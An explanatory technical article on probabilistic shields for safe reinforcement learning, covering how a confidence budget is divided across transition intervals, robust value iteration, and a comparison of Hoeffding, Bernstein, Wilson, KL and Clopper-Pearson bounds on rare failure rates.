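# How shields for reinforcement learning divide a confidence budget, and what wide intervals cost

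## Shields built from estimated probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Errors are harmless in a board game, but a delivery drone that learns this way will hit buildings. A shield is a separate component that blocks the agent's riskiest actions during and after training and otherwise does not interfere with learning.

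A shield needs a model of the environment to tell which actions are risky, and in most applications engineers have to estimate that model from data. Because any estimate can be wrong, they fix the total probability of error they will accept, called the confidence budget (δ), and divide it among the thousands or millions of numbers in the model. Each number gets a margin of error, which is wider when its share of the budget is smaller. When the margins are wide, the shield blocks some safe actions.

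### States, actions and risk

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state-action pair (a state and one of its actions). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A transition is a state, an action and one possible next state, so a pair with five possible next states has five transitions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random, and the agent tries to find a policy with high expected reward.

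The survey article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a drone on a grid as its running example. The states are cells, the actions are the four compass directions, and wind sometimes pushes the drone into an unintended cell.

A safety specification defines what counts as failure. The simplest kind lists bad states for the agent to avoid, such as a collision. A reach-avoid specification also names goal states, and the agent must reach one of them without entering a bad state on the way. Designers often add a horizon, the number of steps the specification covers, because an accident with a tiny chance at every step becomes certain if the agent runs forever.

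The risk of an action is the probability of a violation after taking it, *if the agent then acts as safely as it can*. For the avoid-only case, two equations define it:

risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′)

risk(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and otherwise the smallest risk(s, a) among the actions available in s

Value iteration solves the equations by setting the risk to 1 in the bad states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applying them to every state. Each sweep extends the horizon by one step, so twenty sweeps give the risk over twenty steps.

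A threshold shield allows an action when its risk is at most a fixed threshold θ. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance, or wait for the agent's choice and overrule it if the risk exceeds θ.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

Much of this work goes back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020). Its shield uses a relative rule, a detail that descriptions often blur. The shield multiplies an action's risk by a strictness factor between 0 and 1 and allows the action if the product does not exceed the risk of the safest action in that state. With a factor of 0.2 and a safest risk of 1%, it allows any action with a risk of up to 5%. A factor of 1 allows only the safest actions, and a factor of 0 blocks nothing. The paper mentions an absolute threshold only in passing and warns that it can leave a state with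 no permitted action.

The approach worked well on small problems. In a Pac-Man maze of 9 by 7 cells with one ghost, the agent won 84% of games during 300 training episodes with a shield and 4% without one. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without a shield. The shield looks only ten steps ahead, so it cannot keep Pac-Man from being slowly surrounded.

Later shields mostly use the absolute threshold, with a relative one only as a fallback. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026), if no action in a state meets θ, the shield allows the safest action and any other within a small margin κ of it.

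An absolute threshold gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to, because the shield applies it afresh in every state and ignores risks the agent has already run. If θ is 10% and the agent can take an 8% risk at each of ten steps, the shield may allow all ten, which gives about a 57% chance of at least one accident. Some newer designs track a violation budget that shrinks as the agent uses it up, but the threshold rule remains common because it takes little computation and is easy to look up.

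### From point estimates to intervals

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are correct. Jansen and colleagues estimated theirs by counting how the ghosts moved in small mazes, and treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

Observed frequencies can make unsafe actions look safe. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true crash probability of 15%, and θ is 10%, so every action should fail. If each action is sampled 20 times, it passes if it crashes at most twice, which happens about 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is therefore above 99%. An agent limited to the actions the shield permits will then take exactly those whose risk the data understated. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in full experiments, where shields built on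 observed frequencies often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, though their rewards looked good.

The remedy is to replace each estimate with a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, called its coverage. The interval's half-width is the distance from its centre to either end. An MDP whose transitions carry intervals instead of single probabilities is an interval MDP. It represents a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each way of choosing probabilities within the intervals that sum to 1 for each state-action pair. Most constructions also assume a known graph, which means the builder knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) makes this assumption and keeps the lower end of every interval above zero, so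 that every possible transition stays in the model.

When the data are consistent with a range of models, an action has a range of possible risks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the acceptable limit is 20%. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows the action. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks it, and only this approach can support a safety guarantee.

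### Letting an adversary choose the probabilities

The number a robust shield needs is the worst-case risk: the highest risk that the intervals permit. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field, describe the calculation as a game. The agent picks an action, and then an imaginary opponent, traditionally called nature, picks the transition probabilities from the permitted set so as to hurt the agent most. Robust value iteration is ordinary value iteration with the opponent's move added to each sweep:

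worst-case risk(s, a) = the largest value of [sum over s′ of p(s′) × worst-case risk(s′)], over all distributions p that fit inside the intervals

With interval probabilities, the opponent's best move is to start every successor at the lower end of its interval. It then gives the remaining probability to the riskiest successor until that one reaches its upper end, then to the next riskiest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

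For example, an action might have three successors with risks of 0, 0.2 and 1 and estimated probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. Its estimated risk is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.15. If the probability intervals are 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.05 to 0.15, the lower ends add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to assign. In the worst case, the riskiest successor gets 0.10 of this, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.15, and the middle one gets the other 0.25, which brings it to 0.35. The worst-case risk is 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.22. If θ is 0.2, a shield that uses the estimates would allow this action, but one that uses the intervals would block it.

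The method is fast because the opponent chooses the probabilities for each state-action pair separately. The drawback is that the opponent can choose the worst case for every pair at once, even when a single physical cause, such as a gust of wind, affects them all and could not plausibly have a different strength in each.

### Why one wrong interval matters

A 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. A model with 1,000 such intervals will therefore contain about 50 wrong ones, and a single wrong interval can make a shield fail. For example, if a corridor fifty cells long ends at a ledge, and the interval for slipping off the ledge lies entirely below the true probability, value iteration carries the error back cell by cell until the step into the corridor looks safe. Taking the minimum estimated risk over actions adds to the underestimate, because the smallest of many noisy estimates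 tends to be too low.

So the guarantee has to cover all the intervals together, and the tool for that is the union bound. Let interval *i* miss the true value with probability at most δᵢ, and let N be the number of intervals that miss. Whenever at least one misses, N is at least 1, so the probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the average value of N. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whatever the connections between the terms. Therefore

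P(at least one interval misses) ≤ average of N ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

If the shares add up to at most δ, the whole model is right with probability at least 1 − δ.

The union bound does not require the intervals to be independent, and in a learned model they are not. The intervals for the successors of one state-action pair come from the same samples, so when one successor turns up too often, the others together must turn up too rarely. Even when intervals are independent, the bound is only slightly conservative. For 1,000 independent intervals and a budget of 0.05, an exact calculation allows each a share of 0.0000513, and the union bound allows 0.00005. The bound becomes loose when errors tend to occur together, because it counts the same event several times.

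Galesloot and colleagues prove their shield safe as follows. If every interval contains its true value, the true model is one of those over which the worst case is taken. The worst-case risk of every action is then at least its true risk, so any action that meets the threshold in the worst case also meets it in reality. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain their true values, and the guarantee then holds for every state and action at once.

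Intervals that cover the whole model are sufficient for a safe shield, but not necessary. If an interval lies entirely above the true crash probability, the shield is too cautious but still safe. Errors about states the agent can never reach do no harm either. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) makes a similar argument about guarantees on a policy's value. Confidence regions give a bound for every policy, but the guarantee only has to hold for the policy that the robust calculation selects. Smaller sets can therefore give the same assurance, though they may be harder to construct. The same applies to threshold shields, whose guarantee only concerns the safest way of continuing after each action. Covering the whole model is still attractive because the proof is short and the same intervals work for any threshold.

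### What caution costs the agent

Permissiveness is how much of the truly safe behaviour a shield leaves open. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) make this precise in terms of which policies a shield leaves unchanged. An ideal shield would leave every safe policy unchanged and make every unsafe one safe, but they prove that no shield can always do both, even when the probabilities are known exactly. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms, each half the time, and each room has a safe action and a fatal one. If the specification tolerates a 50% chance of death, a policy may take the fatal action in one room but not in both, which would kill the agent for certain. The shield's decision depends only on the current room, so to stop a policy that takes the fatal action in both, it must forbid that action in at least one room. It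 then also interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only in that room.

Some loss is therefore unavoidable. To see how much of it comes from limited data, one can compare a learned shield with what Brorholt and colleagues call the oracle, a shield that applies the same rule to the true probabilities.

For example, a drone's model might have three states: a start, a depot and a crash. From the start, the drone can take a shortcut, which crashes 5% of the time, or a detour, which crashes 1% of the time. Reaching the depot earns 10 points by the shortcut and 6 by the detour. Both actions are safe because their crash probabilities are below the threshold θ of 10%. Engineers try each action 400 times and happen to see exactly the true rates, with 20 crashes on the shortcut and 4 on the detour. The model has four transitions, so splitting a confidence budget of 0.1 equally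 gives each one 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for margins of error, then gives each interval a half-width of about 0.074.

| Action | True risk | Worst-case risk | Oracle, θ = 0.10 | Learned shield, θ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.05 | 0.124 | allows | blocks |
| Detour | 0.01 | 0.084 | allows | allows |

The shield blocked the shortcut even though the estimate for it was exactly right. The shortcut's expected reward was 9.5 points, compared with 5.94 for the detour. About 880 trials at the same crash rate would have narrowed the interval enough for the shield to allow the shortcut. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield cannot distinguish an action that the data show to be risky from one with little data. If the shield then blocks the action, the agent never collects the missing data.

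One measure of the damage is the number of truly safe actions that the shield blocks, which is one of two in this example. This count weights all states equally, including those the agent would seldom visit. A second measure, the fallback rate, is the share of time the agent spends in states where no action meets the threshold. It is zero here, but would rise to 100% if θ were lowered to 6%, because neither action would pass, though both would still be truly safe. When the rate is high, the threshold guarantee mostly doesn't apply, since the fallback rule may allow actions whose worst-case risk is above θ.

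Reward lost relative to the oracle, 3.56 points per run at the original threshold, is the measure closest to what a user cares about, but it is also the easiest to misread. With θ at 6% and a fallback margin κ of 0.05, the learned shield allows both actions, so the agent loses no reward even though the shield certifies nothing. Brorholt and colleagues found a similar case in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, where their learned shield, mostly running on its fallback rule, got slightly more reward than the oracle because it allowed slightly riskier flying.

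## An offline shield that gives every transition the same share

The union bound only requires the shares to add up to δ, so the simplest choice is to make them equal. Galesloot and colleagues do this in their shield for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. An earlier policy, called the baseline, generated the data. For example, a water company might have years of logs from its old pump controller and not want a learning program to experiment on the pumps.

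A fixed dataset makes the effect of the shares easy to see, because nobody can collect more samples where an interval is too wide. Besides the data, the method needs the unsafe states, the goal states, the known graph, a risk threshold θ and a confidence budget δ.

### From counts to permitted actions

The first step is to count the number of times n that each state-action pair occurs in the dataset, and the number of times k that it led to a particular successor. The ratio k/n estimates the probability of that transition. Galesloot and colleagues use a slightly adjusted ratio, which causes a problem for the guarantee, but the plain ratio is enough to understand the method.

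The second step divides the budget. If the whole model has m transitions, each interval gets a share of δ/m.

The third step turns each share into a half-width. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the frequency in n independent trials differs from the true probability p by η or more:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nη²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the share and solving for η gives the half-width:

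η = √( ln(2 / share) / (2n) ) = √( ln(2m / δ) / (2n) )

The interval runs from k/n − η to k/n + η. The method trims any part that falls below a tiny positive number or above 1. The half-width doesn't depend on k, so a transition that never occurred gets the same margin as one that occurred half the time. (Other inequalities take k into account and give rare events narrower intervals.)

In the last two steps, as in any robust shield, the method computes the worst-case risk of every action by robust value iteration and allows the actions whose worst-case risk is below θ.

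For example, suppose a model has 10,000 transitions, δ is 0.05, and the dataset contains 1,000 samples of one of a drone's actions. The drone reached the intended cell 900 times, drifted into a side cell 90 times and crashed 10 times. The half-width is 0.080 for all three successors. If the worst-case risk is 2% from the intended cell and 10% from the side cell, the observed frequencies give a risk of about 4%. In the worst case, the crash probability rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and the probability of the intended cell falls from 0.90 to 0.82. This raises the risk to about 12%, so a shield with a 10% threshold blocks the action.

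Hoeffding's inequality assumes n independent draws from one fixed distribution. Suilen and colleagues, in their work on anytime learning, justify this by the Markov property, which lets one cut each recorded run into separate draws. This justification is incomplete because n itself depends on earlier outcomes. For example, a drone that crashes in a cell doesn't return to it on that run. A strict proof has to cover every value n could take, and one way is to divide each share again by the largest possible n. If that is 10,000, the half-width in the drone example grows from 0.080 to 0.105.

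### How width depends on the number of intervals

The number of intervals appears only inside a logarithm, so dividing the budget equally widens the intervals much less than one might expect. For a total budget of δ = 0.05, the table shows the half-width at 1,000 samples per pair and the number of samples needed to reduce it to 0.05.

| Intervals (m) | Share of each | Half-width at n = 1,000 | Samples for a half-width of 0.05 |
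|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.043 | 738 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.064 | 1,659 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 0.080 | 2,580 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 0.094 | 3,501 |

Each hundredfold increase in m adds the same 921 samples to the last column. At a fixed sample size, dividing the budget among 64,000 intervals doubles the half-width of a single interval, and tripling it takes more than six trillion intervals. The growth is slow because the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of samples, so an interval with a tiny share of the budget needs only a few times more data than one with a large share.

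The row with 10,000 intervals makes a convenient reference case: m = 10,000, δ = 0.05, and a half-width of 0.080 at 1,000 samples.

Large models have wide intervals mainly because the same data must cover more state-action pairs. Suppose a dataset has 10 million samples, spread evenly, and each pair has four successors. With 1,000 pairs, each has 10,000 samples, and the half-width at δ = 0.05 is 0.024. With 100,000 pairs, each has only 100 samples, and the half-width is 0.288, about twelve times as large. Having fewer samples per pair widens the interval by a factor of ten, and the smaller share of δ for each transition widens it by a further factor of less than 1.2.

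Real datasets are not spread evenly across pairs, so equal shares give intervals of very different widths. In the reference case, the half-width is 0.254 for a pair with 100 samples and 0.025 for a pair with 10,000.

### Where the recipe comes from

The equal split comes from statistical model checking, which uses simulated runs to estimate the probability that a system has some property, such as eventually reaching a goal. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, wanted a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that the answer lies within a stated distance of the truth with a stated probability. An earlier algorithm offered this guarantee but would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update on a toy model with one uncertain action. Ashok and colleagues instead estimated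 the individual transition probabilities and gave each an equal share of the error budget. On the toy model, five samples lowered the upper limit on the chance of reaching the goal from 1 to 0.68.

Their version uses the budget less efficiently than the offline shield does. In their hardest setting, the algorithm is given a minimum transition probability but not the number of successors each pair has. If the minimum is 0.01, a pair can have at most 100 successors, so the algorithm sets aside 100 shares for each pair. If each pair has only four successors, that is 25 times as many shares as it needs, which raises the half-width from 0.080 to 0.090 in the reference case.

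Their algorithm alternates between simulating and estimating, and each round of estimates could be wrong, so they also have to divide the budget among rounds. The first round gets half, the second a quarter, and so on. By the tenth round, the shares are about a thousand times smaller than they would be with a single round, and the half-width in the reference case would be 0.100. An offline shield builds its model once, so it doesn't need to divide its budget this way.

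Knowing the number of successors still helped Ashok and colleagues a great deal, though mostly for other reasons. With that knowledge, their algorithm no longer had to allow for undiscovered transitions that could lead anywhere. It brought the uncertainty in the final answer below 0.1 within six minutes on 14 of 16 benchmarks. Without that knowledge, it did so on only six, even with half an hour.

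Suilen and colleagues applied the recipe in the setting that shields now use, where the graph and the exact number of transitions are known and each transition gets an interval with two ends. (Ashok and colleagues needed only the lower ends.) They used it as a baseline for their own method, which updates intervals differently and gives no such guarantee. Their printed formula mistakenly divides the half-width by the number of transitions, which would make the intervals thousands of times too narrow in a model with 10,000 transitions. The proof requires dividing the error probability instead, as Galesloot and colleagues do.

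This method has lasted because it is simple and easy to prove correct. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) described the equal split with Hoeffding's inequality as the state of the art in their field, but also called it naive. Ashok and colleagues had already suggested an unequal split as future work, so that states the system seldom visits would need fewer samples.

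### Pac-Man with a 1% threshold

The largest test in the offline shield paper is a simplified Pac-Man. The agent starts in one corner of a 7 by 7 maze and must reach the opposite corner while two ghosts move at random. Each state consists of the positions of the agent and both ghosts, which gives 49 × 49 × 49 = 117,649 states and, with four actions in each, 470,596 state-action pairs. The confidence budget is 0.1 and the threshold θ is 0.01, the strictest in the paper.

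Suppose the graph shows that an action could lead to a collision, but in n samples it never did. The estimated probability is zero, and the upper end of the interval is simply the half-width. For the action to pass, that half-width has to fall to 0.01. Even with only one successor per pair, the model would have 470,596 intervals, each with a share of about 0.0000002. The number of samples needed is then

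n = ln(2 / share) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 16.06 / 0.0002 ≈ 80,000

With sixteen successors per pair, which two ghosts with four moves each could produce, it is about 94,000. If every pair needed 80,000 samples, the dataset would need about 38 billion steps. The same arithmetic applies to any successor whose worst-case risk is close to 1, such as a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

Pac-Man needs so many samples mostly because its threshold is low. The smallest benchmarks in the paper include a set of randomly generated MDPs with 50 states (100 in one passage, which would change little here), four actions per state, four successors per action and a threshold of 0.2. In these MDPs, a hazard that never occurred needs about 121 samples before the upper end of its interval falls to the threshold. Pac-Man needs about 660 times as many. The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of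 the threshold, so lowering θ from 0.2 to 0.01 accounts for a factor of 400, while the far larger number of intervals accounts for a factor of less than 1.7.

A Pac-Man pair with eight samples or fewer has a half-width above 1, so its intervals run from almost 0 to 1 and give no information about its transition probabilities.

So in many Pac-Man states, no action is likely to meet the threshold. Some of these states would have no passing action even with the true probabilities, because an agent next to two randomly moving ghosts often has no option with a risk below 1%. The paper's safety theorem doesn't apply to these states because it assumes a feasible threshold, meaning that every state has at least one action that passes.

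The fallback rule applies instead, with a margin κ of 0.01 in Pac-Man. If three actions have worst-case risks of 0.620, 0.625 and 0.800, the shield allows the first two, although both risks are far above the threshold. The rule ranks the actions but does not certify any of them as safe. When data are very scarce, several actions may all have worst-case risks close to 1, and the shield then allows them all.

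The ranking also depends on how often the baseline tried each action. If two actions have the same estimated risk, the one with more samples has narrower intervals and looks safer. The Pac-Man baseline moves up or right half the time and chooses uniformly at random the other half, so in an open cell it goes up or right about three times as often as down or left. The half-widths for down and left are about 1.7 times as large as those for up and right. The fallback rule therefore tends to favour up and right, which in this task lead towards the goal. If the baseline usually did the wrong thing, the rule would tend to favour the wrong actions.

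### Why the shield raised reward

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four benchmarks, which were the random MDPs, Pac-Man, Frozen Lake (crossing a slippery 8 by 8 grid with holes in it) and Wet Chicken (steering a boat as close as possible to a waterfall without going over). They combined it with SPIBB and DUIPI, two algorithms that try to improve on a baseline. SPIBB copies the baseline for any state-action pair that occurs only a few times in the data and optimises the rest. DUIPI lowers the value of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The shielded versions first remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the remaining actions.

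The paper reports the average reward over 1,000 runs of each experiment and the average over the ten worst runs. The second average shows what happens when the dataset is unlucky.

With small datasets, the shield raised the average reward even though it restricts the agent's choices, and the improvement was even clearer in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well.

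The gain has several causes. In the model that SPIBB optimises, a transition that never occurred in the data has probability zero, so an action with a few lucky samples looks perfectly safe. The shield's model includes that transition because it is in the known graph, and gives it a wide interval. The baselines were also poor. They acted at random half the time in three of the benchmarks and 95% of the time in Wet Chicken, so copying them where data were scarce meant copying dangerous behaviour. Finally, every unsafe state in these benchmarks has a negative reward and every safe state has a reward of zero or more, so avoiding danger was already a large part of earning reward.

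The comparison therefore favours the shield, because the shield uses information about the graph that SPIBB doesn't, and because safety and reward rarely conflict in these tasks. A comparison with an unshielded algorithm that also used the graph would be fairer, and it would show how much of the gain comes from the intervals. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield may block high-reward actions that carry a small risk.

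The results also don't measure how much performance is lost to wide intervals, because the experiments don't include a comparison with an oracle. The Frozen Lake results give some indication. With small datasets, the shielded policies earned just above zero because they stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. They did better than the unshielded policies, which also never reached the goal and sometimes fell in, but far worse than a well-informed shield could allow.

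### Why more data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse

In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline (the old policy with the blocked actions removed and no further optimisation) earned less reward as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues attribute this to their fixed threshold. More data narrow the intervals, which lowers the worst-case risks, so more actions pass the threshold.

An action in the random MDPs that leads to a trap 15% of the time and is otherwise harmless meets the 20% limit set by θ = 0.2. The shield still blocks it until the half-width falls to 0.05, which takes about 1,900 samples. During that time the wide interval makes the limit stricter in practice than the designers intended, and the largely random baseline has to choose among the other actions. Afterwards the shield correctly allows the action. The baseline then takes it as often as it used to, and 15% of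 those attempts end in the trap.

For a single hazard, that stricter limit is θ minus the half-width. In the random MDPs it is about 0.10 with 500 samples per pair and 0.17 with 5,000. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that worked well on small datasets and kept them for the large ones, so part of the benefit they measured on small datasets came from this hidden extra caution. The optimised policies were less affected by the looser limit on large datasets, because an optimiser can avoid a newly permitted action that earns little reward, whereas a random baseline can't.

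This makes a threshold tuned by reward hard to interpret. A θ of 0.2 that performs well with 500 samples may in practice limit risk to about 0.1, and the shield should become more permissive with more data. If the real requirement is 10%, it is better to set θ to 0.1 and accept that the shield will allow few actions at first.

### The smoothed estimate in the middle of the interval

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an interval around the observed frequency k/n. Galesloot and colleagues, like Suilen and colleagues before them, put a smoothed estimate in the middle instead. They add a few imaginary observations to the count of every successor, so that a handful of samples can't produce an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. With α − 1 imaginary observations for each of the pair's s successors, the estimate is

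(k + α − 1) / (n + s(α − 1))

This is a standard Bayesian estimate, but it moves the interval away from the place where the inequality guarantees coverage. The size of the shift is

[s(α − 1) / (n + s(α − 1))] × (1/s − k/n)

so smoothing pulls every estimate towards 1/s, the value it would have if all successors were equally likely.

The paper sets α to 10 in Pac-Man, which adds nine imaginary observations per successor. For a pair with four successors and 1,000 samples, this moves the estimate for a successor that never occurred from 0 to 0.009, about a tenth of the half-width of about 0.093. As the number of samples n grows, the shift falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the half-width, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. At 80,000 samples the shift is about 0.0001.

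With many successors and few samples, the shift can be larger than the half-width. Suppose a pair has 16 successors, and one with a true probability of 0.9 turns up in 90 of 100 samples. The observed frequency is exactly right, but the smoothed estimate is 99/244, or 0.41. With the same confidence budget and the 7.5 million intervals of a Pac-Man model with 16 successors per pair, the half-width is 0.31, so the interval ends at 0.71 and misses the true value. Almost any typical sample of that size would give the same result. The claim that all intervals hold with probability 1 − δ is therefore false in general for smoothed estimates.

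Smoothing affects safety less than that suggests. For a hazard rarer than 1/s, it raises the estimate and makes the shield more cautious. In the random MDPs, where α is 5, clearing a hazard that never occurred takes about 156 samples instead of about 121. For a hazard more common than 1/s, smoothing lowers the estimate, but never below 1/s. With four successors that is 0.25, so an action with such a hazard still fails a threshold of 0.2. The proof is more likely to fail where a pair has many successors of moderate risk, because smoothing can then understate their combined probability.

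This is easy to fix by centring the intervals on k/n, as Meggendorfer and colleagues do, or by keeping the smoothed centre and widening each interval by the size of its shift, which the formula gives from the counts. In the Pac-Man example with four successors, the second option would add 0.009 to each side of the interval for the successor that never occurred.

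## One rare failure bounded by Hoeffding, Bernstein, Clopper-Pearson and KL

Hoeffding's half-width doesn't depend on the fraction of tries that led to a successor, which makes it a poor fit for shields because the successors that determine whether an action passes are usually rare. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin toss and 0.0099 for a crash that happens 1% of the time. For the same number of tries, estimates of the crash rate therefore scatter about a fifth as much as estimates for the coin. Hoeffding's half-width is the same for both, so it has to be wide enough for the coin.

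Several other formulas also use the number of failures. To compare them, take an action that either fails, by leading directly to an unsafe state, or succeeds and leaves the agent permanently safe. Its failure probability p is unknown, and n tries have produced k failures. The interval for p gets the same share of the confidence budget as in the reference case, 0.000005. The upper end of that interval is the action's worst-case risk, so the shield allows the action once it falls to the threshold θ.

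McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, suggest judging a confidence interval's margin of error relative to the event's probability p. A margin of 0.05 may be acceptable when p is 0.1, but it is too large when p is 0.001, because it is fifty times p. They recommend margins between 10% and 50% of p.

They also show that the textbook formula, the Wald interval, can fail badly. It extends a fixed number of estimated standard deviations on each side of k/n. For p = 0.001 and about 600 tries, a 95% Wald interval contains the true value only 45% of the time, because about 55% of such samples contain no failures. In those samples the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. A shield that used this interval would treat every action without a recorded failure as perfectly safe.

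### Four intervals that use the failure count

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published their interval in 1934. Its upper end is the largest p at which k or fewer failures in n tries would still have a probability of at least half the share. Its lower end is the smallest p at which k or more failures would. Statistical libraries compute both ends from the beta distribution:

upper = B(1 − share/2; k + 1, n − k)

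lower = B(share/2; k, n − k + 1)

B(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b puts a fraction q of its probability. The lower end is 0 when k = 0, and the upper end is 1 when k = n. The case k = 0 needs no beta distribution, because the chance of no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to half the share gives

upper = 1 − (share/2)^(1/n) ≈ ln(2 / share) / n

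The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

If tries are independent, p is constant and the number of tries is fixed in advance, the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage is at least the promised level for every p. Coverage is usually higher than promised because k must be a whole number, and the interval is then wider than necessary. For 95% intervals with a margin of 40% of p, McGrath and Burke found that it needs roughly 40% more samples than the common approximate formulas. As Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, an approximate interval reaches the promised coverage only on average over all values of p and may fall short for some of them. A shield's important transitions have probabilities near 0, where approximations tend to be worst, so correct coverage on average is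 little help.

The Bernoulli KL interval takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a probability p explains an observed frequency q:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Chernoff's bound limits the chance of observing a frequency of q or less, when the true probability p is higher, to exp(−n × kl(q, p)). The same limit applies in the other direction. The interval therefore contains every p for which

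n × kl(k/n, p) ≤ ln(2 / share)

A few steps of bisection find the ends of the KL interval, which requires the same assumptions as Clopper-Pearson. Hoeffding's interval comes from replacing the divergence kl(q, p) with its lower bound 2(q − p)², so the KL interval never extends beyond it. The KL interval is never narrower than Clopper-Pearson's, because Chernoff's bound overstates the probability of an extreme count. With no failures, the bound is exact and the two intervals have the same upper end.

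The Wilson score interval uses the normal approximation, but it computes the standard deviation from each candidate p instead of from the data. With a continuity correction, which allows for k being a whole number, it keeps every p for which

|k/n − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/(2n)

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves half the share in each tail of the normal curve. For a share of 0.000005, z is about 4.56. Solving for the upper end gives

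upper = [2k + z² + 1 + z√(z² + 2 − 1/n + 4k(1 − k/n) − 4k/n)] / [2(n + z²)]

The lower end for failures is 1 minus the upper end for successes.

Sources disagree about whether the corrected Wilson interval is sound. Meggendorfer and two colleagues originally listed it with Hoeffding and Clopper-Pearson as a method that guarantees coverage for every p. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), which all three also co-wrote, classes it as unsound because coverage falls short at high confidence levels and for p close to 0 or 1, both of which are typical of shields.

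A direct calculation supports the later verdict. Suppose the true p is 0.001 and n is 1,000. The Wilson interval lies entirely above p whenever seven or more failures occur, which happens about 82 times in a million, while the interval's share of the confidence budget allows only five. This miss makes the shield too cautious, which is harmless, and for rare failures the upper end is conservative. But the claim that every interval in the model holds with probability 1 − δ no longer follows. Clopper-Pearson avoids the problem with almost no downside.

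The last method measures the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from Bennett's inequality, which is narrow when the variance is small but requires the true variance. They replace it with the sample variance V, which for k failures in n tries is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)). Their theorem bounds one side, so an interval with two ends applies it twice, with half the share each time:

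upper = k/n + √(2V ln(4 / share) / n) + 7 ln(4 / share) / (3(n − 1))

The square-root term resembles an ordinary margin of error. One-seventh of the last term comes from Bennett's inequality, and the rest allows for the risk that the sample variance is below the true variance. This risk is serious when failures are rare, because a sample without failures has zero variance. The theorem assumes independent draws and holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including yes-or-no outcomes.

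### Three failure counts in 1,000 tries

The table gives the upper end of each interval for 1,000 tries and a share of 0.000005.

| Method | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.580 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.614 |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.572 |
| Bernoulli KL | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.580 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.572 |

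With 500 failures, the choice of method hardly matters. The empirical Bernstein bound is the loosest because it includes an allowance for error in the sample variance, even though the variance is already at its maximum. With no failures, Hoeffding's bound is more than six times as high as Clopper-Pearson's. The empirical Bernstein bound is about two and a half times as high, almost entirely because of that allowance.

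These differences change which actions the shield allows. With Hoeffding's inequality, the drone action in the previous section failed a 10% threshold. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, the crash probability is at most 0.033 and the probability of reaching the intended cell is at least about 0.85. The worst-case risk is then about 6%, so the shield allows the action. The shortcut in the first section also passes, because the upper end of its interval falls from 0.124 to 0.080.

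### How many failure-free tries an action needs

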